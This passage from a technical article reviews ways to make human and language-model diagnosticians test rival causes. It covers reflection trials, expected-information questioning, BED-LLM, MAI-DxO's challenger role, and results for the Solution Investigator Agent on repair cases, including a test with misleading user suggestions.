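The workflow ranks a hypothesis higher when several analysts reach it. In eight of the nine incidents with an accepted hypothesis, the highest-ranked one came from at least two analysts. This doesn't prove that agreement makes a hypothesis more likely to be correct, because analysts may have agreed on many wrong hypotheses too.

Agreement among the analysts is strong evidence only if they would make different mistakes. Here they worked in separate sessions with different methods, but they used the same model and started from the same event chain. If that chain emphasises slow database queries and omits the connection pool, all four may blame the database. Counting their conclusions as four independent opinions would repeat the error of counting one engineer's guess several times.

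The rule can also push a correct hypothesis down the list. In C02, for example, only the structured analyst found the defect, and the workflow ranked its hypothesis third. Overall, the more lenient engineer accepted the first-ranked hypothesis in seven of nine incidents, compared with 4.7 expected from a random order. The stricter engineer accepted it in two of four, about what a random order would give.

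Seegers and colleagues suggest measuring how often each analyst's confidence is justified and using that to weight its contribution, which might protect a well-supported hypothesis that only one analyst found. An engineer can also test such a hypothesis directly, in C02 by checking whether the search for dangerous terrain switched off when the truck exceeded the threshold. The third-ranked hypothesis implied that it had, but a fault confined to the speed control would not necessarily have switched it off.

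## Making the diagnostician test rival causes

Withholding a theory from some analysts, as the mining-truck workflow does, gives them a chance to think of other explanations, but someone still has to test those explanations against one another. A person or model that already favours one cause may not make that comparison unprompted, so researchers have tried several ways of requiring it.

### Considering the opposite

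*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) argues that several biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. If so, inducing people to consider the opposite should reduce these biases. The paper tested this in two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test an impression of someone's personality.

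Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer applied the strategy to anchoring. They assumed that an anchor brings to mind facts that agree with it, so looking for reasons against it should bring other facts to mind. When they had experts list arguments against a suggested value, the value influenced the experts less.

Medical researchers have developed a similar procedure called deliberate or guided reflection. As *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes it, physicians first give a diagnosis, then list the findings that support it, the findings that contradict it, and any findings they would expect but do not see. They do the same for alternative diagnoses. In the payments case, slow queries would be expected if the upgrade were at fault, so their absence would count against that diagnosis.

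Staal, Hooftman and Gunput (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, combined 26 studies of reasoning aids and estimated that the aids can improve accuracy slightly. Individual trials of reflection have had conflicting results.

*Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial in which reflection improved diagnostic accuracy. In the trial, 61 final-year medical students diagnosed skin conditions from 12 photographs. After a first diagnosis of each photograph, 33 students reflected on it for three and a half minutes, while the other 28 worked on a crossword. The reflection group's final diagnoses were right 49.7% of the time, compared with 38.4% for the crossword group.

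However, the reflection group had started ahead, at 46.0% compared with 40.5%, and the researchers had assigned whole teaching groups instead of randomising individual students. The change from first to final diagnosis is a fairer measure. Accuracy rose by 3.8 points with reflection and fell by 2.1 without it, a difference of about six points. The crossword also kept students from thinking about the photographs, so more time with each photograph might have helped as much as the procedure did.

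Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, randomly assigned 186 students to diagnose four written cases by first impression or by reflection. They asked one reflection group for two alternative diagnoses and the other for six, although students in the second group managed only three on average. Final accuracy was 47% with first impressions, 42% in the group asked for two alternatives and 41% in the group asked for six. The differences were not statistically significant.

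The two reflection groups listed the right diagnosis in 70% and 72% of cases. In roughly three cases out of ten, a student listed the right diagnosis but chose another. During reflection, students corrected 30 wrong diagnoses but abandoned 40 right ones.

Reflection may help more when there is a specific bias to undo. In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), second-year residents (physicians in specialist training) made errors consistent with overrating diagnoses they had recently seen, and reflecting afterwards tended to counter this. A later attempt to induce the same bias, reported in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, failed.

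Knowing how the rival diseases differ also seems to help. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and de Faria, in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, had 91 residents practise comparing diseases that cause either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea. The residents later saw a case of one disease and then a similar case of another. Those who had not practised on that group of diseases were twice as likely to wrongly repeat the earlier diagnosis. Similarly, an engineer who doesn't know how a connection leak differs from a slow database can list both and still have no way to choose between them.

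### A question that separates the causes

Information theory offers a way to compare questions before asking them. After the engineer names the upgrade, but before anyone reads the logs, the probabilities are 0.43 for the upgrade, 0.36 for the leak and 0.21 for the network. Entropy measures the uncertainty in these figures, in bits:

H = −(0.43 · log₂ 0.43 + 0.36 · log₂ 0.36 + 0.21 · log₂ 0.21) = 1.527

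With three possible causes, entropy ranges from 0, when one cause is certain, to 1.585, when all are equally likely. The expected information from a question is how much its answer will lower the entropy on average.

Suppose the team asks whether the number of connections in use grew over the days before the timeouts. The probability of a "yes" is 0.9 if there is a leak and 0.1 otherwise, so the overall probability of a "yes" is 0.36 × 0.9 + 0.64 × 0.1 = 0.388. Bayes' rule gives the probabilities after each answer:

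| | Upgrade | Leak | Network | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the question | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 1.527 |
| After "yes" | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.797 |
| After "no" | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 1.182 |

The average entropy afterwards is 0.388 × 0.797 + 0.612 × 1.182 = 1.033, so the question yields about 0.49 bits. The next table compares this question with three others, again using invented probabilities.

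| Question | "Yes" if upgrade | "Yes" if leak | "Yes" if network | Expected bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the upgrade take place? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Did the first customer to complain pay by phone? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Did connections in use grow over the days before? | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.49 |
| Are database queries slow? | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.52 |

Checking that the upgrade took place doesn't help identify the cause, because the answer is "yes" whichever cause is right. An agent that confirms the upgrade in the deployment records may add a note that looks like support for the engineer's theory, but the probabilities should stay the same. The question about query speed is slightly better than the one about connections. Although it concerns the suspected cause, it is a good question because a "no" would count heavily against the upgrade.

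These values depend on which causes the agent considers. If the leak isn't on its list, a "yes" to the question about connections is equally likely under both remaining causes, so the question seems to yield 0 bits. Overconfidence has a similar effect, since an agent that gives the upgrade a probability of 0.9 and the other two causes 0.05 each would value the same question at only 0.12 bits. The calculation therefore helps an agent choose among rivals it takes seriously, but it can't restore a cause that a suggestion has led the agent to leave out.

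### Letting a program choose the question

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, built a program that makes this calculation with a language model. BED stands for Bayesian experimental design, the use of expected information to plan experiments. The program repeats four steps:

1. The model lists possible answers to the problem, and the program discards any that conflict with the replies so far.
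2. The model proposes several questions.
3. For each question, the program obtains the model's probability of each reply, assuming in turn that each remaining possibility is true.
4. The program calculates the expected information, asks the best question and records the reply.

It uses an equivalent form of the calculation:

expected information = entropy of the reply − average entropy of the reply once the cause is known

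For the question about connections, this is 0.963 − 0.469 = 0.494. For the question about paying by phone, it is 1 − 1 = 0. A simpler method that uses only the first term, the uncertainty of the reply, would rate the phone question highest.

Choudhury and colleagues tested the program on 20 Questions, a game in which one player identifies something by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. A second model, which knew the target, answered the questions. The table shows the percentage of targets GPT-4o found, out of 100 in each category.

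| How the questions were chosen | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model asks directly | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| The model reasons before each question | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| The model picks from the program's list of questions | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| Expected information, without discarding contradicted possibilities | 25 | 52 | 19 |
| BED-LLM | 93 | 86 | 64 |

Across six models, BED-LLM's success rate was on average 37.4 percentage points higher than that of asking directly. The third and fourth rows help explain why. GPT-4o could propose good questions but was much worse than the formula at picking the best one. It also kept suggesting possibilities that earlier replies had ruled out, which resembles an agent's failure to revise a diagnosis.

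All six models date from 2024. It is also easier to ask about an animal than about a fault, because most answers about an animal are clear and take no work to get. In this game, BED-LLM treats all remaining possibilities as equally likely. A diagnosis agent that did the same would ignore base rates and the engineer's guess, so its designers would have to supply better starting probabilities.

### A role that challenges the leading diagnosis

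Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has a separate role for seeking contrary evidence. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how one language model plays five physicians. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of three diagnoses and updates their probabilities. Dr. Test-Chooser picks tests that distinguish between them. Dr. Challenger argues against the leading diagnosis, points out contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could prove it wrong. Dr. Stewardship objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and Dr. Checklist looks for inconsistencies.

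The researchers tested the system on 304 difficult published hospital cases. It received a short summary of each case and had to request everything else from another model that held the case file. With a plain prompt, OpenAI's o3 was right in 78.6% of cases, at an average medical cost of $7,850. Within MAI-DxO, with no limit on spending, o3 was right in 81.9% of cases, at an average of $4,735. The saving was statistically significant, but o3's gain in accuracy was not. Most of the other models tested did become significantly more accurate within MAI-DxO.

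Nori and colleagues never ran the system without Dr. Challenger, so they did not measure the role's separate effect. They read some cases in which MAI-DxO and plain o3 disagreed, and report that MAI-DxO often looked for contrary evidence and changed direction, while o3 seemed to anchor on first impressions. They credit MAI-DxO's behavior to both Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger.

The main MAI-DxO example illustrates the value of the list of causes more than that of the challenger. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. Plain o3 attributed the illness to an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In MAI-DxO, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of exposure to a poison in the hospital. The panel then asked the patient about hand sanitiser and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

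The challenger is the same model as the other four physicians, so it may overlook the same causes. A team that adds a challenger to a diagnosis agent should compare that agent with an otherwise identical one that has no challenger and can make the same number of queries.

### The Solution Investigator Agent

Marozzo and Liò (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, did make comparisons of this kind for their Solution Investigator Agent, which diagnoses household and mechanical faults using three roles. The Diagnostic Reasoner interviews the user and proposes a cause. The Hypothesis Investigator keeps a weighted list of possible causes and forms its own diagnosis. The Counterfactual Investigator looks for observations that would weaken the leading cause or separate it from a rival.

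In their example, a water pump sometimes fails to start. The Reasoner might propose the pressure switch as the cause, while the Hypothesis Investigator proposes a worn starting capacitor, a part that helps the motor begin to turn. The agent then asks whether the motor is silent or hums when it fails to start. A hum counts against the pressure switch because it suggests that power is reaching the motor, but the cause could be a mechanical obstruction rather than the capacitor. Even when the two roles agree, the agent keeps asking questions, up to a limit of 20, as long as an untested rival remains and it has a useful question left.

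The Reasoner never sees the other role's list or weights, much as the Volvo workflow uses separate sessions. If the two final diagnoses differ, the agent keeps the Reasoner's unless a cited observation favours the other and passes a separate check. The agent may list a cause the user suggests, but it isn't supposed to treat the suggestion itself as evidence.

After each informative answer, a program updates the weight w of every cause i:

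new wᵢ = old wᵢ · φᵢ / (old w₁ · φ₁ + … + old wₙ · φₙ)

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with φ in place of the likelihood. The model estimates how well the answer fits each cause, and the program converts these estimates into values of φ. The largest value can be at most twice the smallest. Marozzo and Liò call the weights heuristic and do not treat them as calibrated probabilities.

The limit deliberately makes the weights slow to change. In the payments case, a "yes" to the question about connections should raise the leak's weight from 0.36 to 0.84, because a "yes" is nine times as likely with a leak. With a factor of two, the weight would reach only 0.53. This protects the list from one misleading answer, but it also produces the insufficient adjustment typical of anchoring. The harm is limited because the weights alone don't determine the final diagnosis.

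### Results on 100 repair cases

Marozzo and Liò used 100 solved cases from repair forums. A simulated user used what the original poster had reported before the solution appeared to answer the diagnostician's questions. An automatic evaluator then scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100 against the solution that forum users had reported. A score of 100 meant the right part and the right failure, about 75 could mean the right subsystem, and about 50 meant only the right general area, so the scores are not percentages of correct diagnoses. Gemini 3.8 Flash served as the diagnostician, the user and the evaluator.

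| Method | Average score | 95% interval | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution Investigator Agent | 79.2 | 72.7 to 83.7 | 5.2 |
| Interactive reasoning | 72.8 | 66.8 to 79.8 | 3.7 |
| Up to five questions, then a diagnosis | 72.3 | 64.7 to 79.5 | 5.0 |
| ReAct | 69.0 | 60.5 to 77.0 | 2.8 |
| Reasoning without questions | 67.5 | 58.5 to 76.0 | 0 |
| Direct answer | 67.3 | 59.3 to 75.0 | 0 |
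| Tree of Thoughts | 61.5 | 52.5 to 70.0 | 2.5 |

In interactive reasoning, the model reasons, asks questions as it sees fit and revises its diagnosis. Tree of Thoughts develops several lines of reasoning and drops the weaker ones. With the five-question method, the model asked almost as many questions as the agent but scored 6.9 points lower, so the number of questions alone doesn't explain the agent's lead.

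The agent could still be better than interactive reasoning even though their intervals overlap, because both diagnosed the same cases and much of each interval reflects differences in difficulty between cases. An interval for the average difference per case would be more informative, but Marozzo and Liò don't report one. The agent also led by 6.2 points with GPT-5.6 Terra and by 7.7 with Claude Sonnet 5, so its lead is less likely to be a fluke of one model, although a lucky choice of cases could have favoured it with all three.

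The researchers then removed one component at a time. The last column gives the score the agent would have achieved if it had always chosen the best cause on its list.

| Version | Final score | Best cause on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Complete agent | 79.2 | 89.2 |
| Without the structured investigation of causes | 72.8 | 84.7 |
| Without counterfactual challenges | 74.0 | 85.5 |
| Without follow-up questions | 75.0 | 85.0 |
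| Without the final comparison of diagnoses | 76.0 | 89.2 |
| Without adding new causes | 76.5 | 79.3 |
| Without updating weights | 78.5 | 88.5 |

Removing the counterfactual challenges lowered performance by 5.2 points. MAI-DxO's Dr. Challenger lacks this kind of evidence. Updating the weights contributed only 0.7 points, so the agent seems to benefit more from asking about rival causes than from updating the weights this way. Marozzo and Liò give no intervals for these versions either, and the smaller differences may be due to chance.

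### Listing the right cause and choosing it

The complete agent's final score was ten points lower than the score of the best cause on its list. For Tree of Thoughts, the gap was 22.5 points. The medical students in the trial by Lambe and colleagues had the same difficulty when they listed the right diagnosis but chose another.

Letting the agent add causes during the investigation raised the best score on its list by 9.9 points, from 79.3 to 89.2, but raised the score of its final diagnosis by only 2.7. The final comparison of the two diagnoses added 3.2 points to that score without changing the list.

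A longer list also has a better chance of including the right cause by luck. Tree of Thoughts recorded 21 causes per case and the Solution Investigator Agent nine, so the best score on a list can make a method look better than it is. The gap doesn't always reflect poor judgement, either. If the pump's owner never noticed whether the motor hummed, the right cause may be on the list with no evidence to single it out. An agent that has to name one cause should then also report the rivals it couldn't exclude and the observation that would distinguish them.

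### Ten cases with a misleading suggestion

Marozzo and Liò also tested the effect of wrong suggestions on ten selected cases, running each with and without a sentence in which the user proposed a plausible but incorrect cause.

| | Without the suggestion | With the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Average final score | 80 | 76 |
| Best cause on the list, average score | 90 | 85 |
| Exactly right diagnosis | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
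| Exactly right cause on the list | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Agent chose the suggested cause | Not reported | 2 of 10 |

The suggestion lowered the score in three cases. It also seems to have affected which causes the agent considered, since the exact cause appeared on one fewer list. Differences this small could be due to chance, and we don't know how often the agent would have chosen the suggested causes anyway.

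Only the Solution Investigator Agent took this test, so the result can't show that it resists suggestions better than a model with a plain prompt. Running interactive reasoning on the same ten pairs would have allowed that comparison. An agent that demands independent support for everything a user proposes might also reject correct suggestions, but the test included none.

### Training with right and wrong suggestions

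Developers can also train the model itself to ask better questions. Marozzo and Liò describe ALFA, a 2025 method that does this for clinical questions. It trains models on preferences between questions, based on qualities such as clarity, relevance to the diagnosis, whether the patient can answer, and whether the question avoids bias in the range of diagnoses considered. This training could reduce biased search, but it doesn't directly teach the model how much weight to give a suggested cause.

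Teaching a model to test a suggested cause against its rivals would require training cases with both correct and incorrect suggestions. If the suggestions were all correct or all incorrect, the model could learn to accept or reject every one without testing it.

The reward should also depend on the model's probabilities. One suitable reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true cause:

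reward = log P(true cause)

Over many tickets, a model earns the highest average reward by reporting the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives. On tickets like the payments case, a model that ignored the engineer would give the upgrade too low a probability and lose reward whenever she was right, while a model that deferred to her would give it too high a probability and lose reward whenever the leak was the cause.
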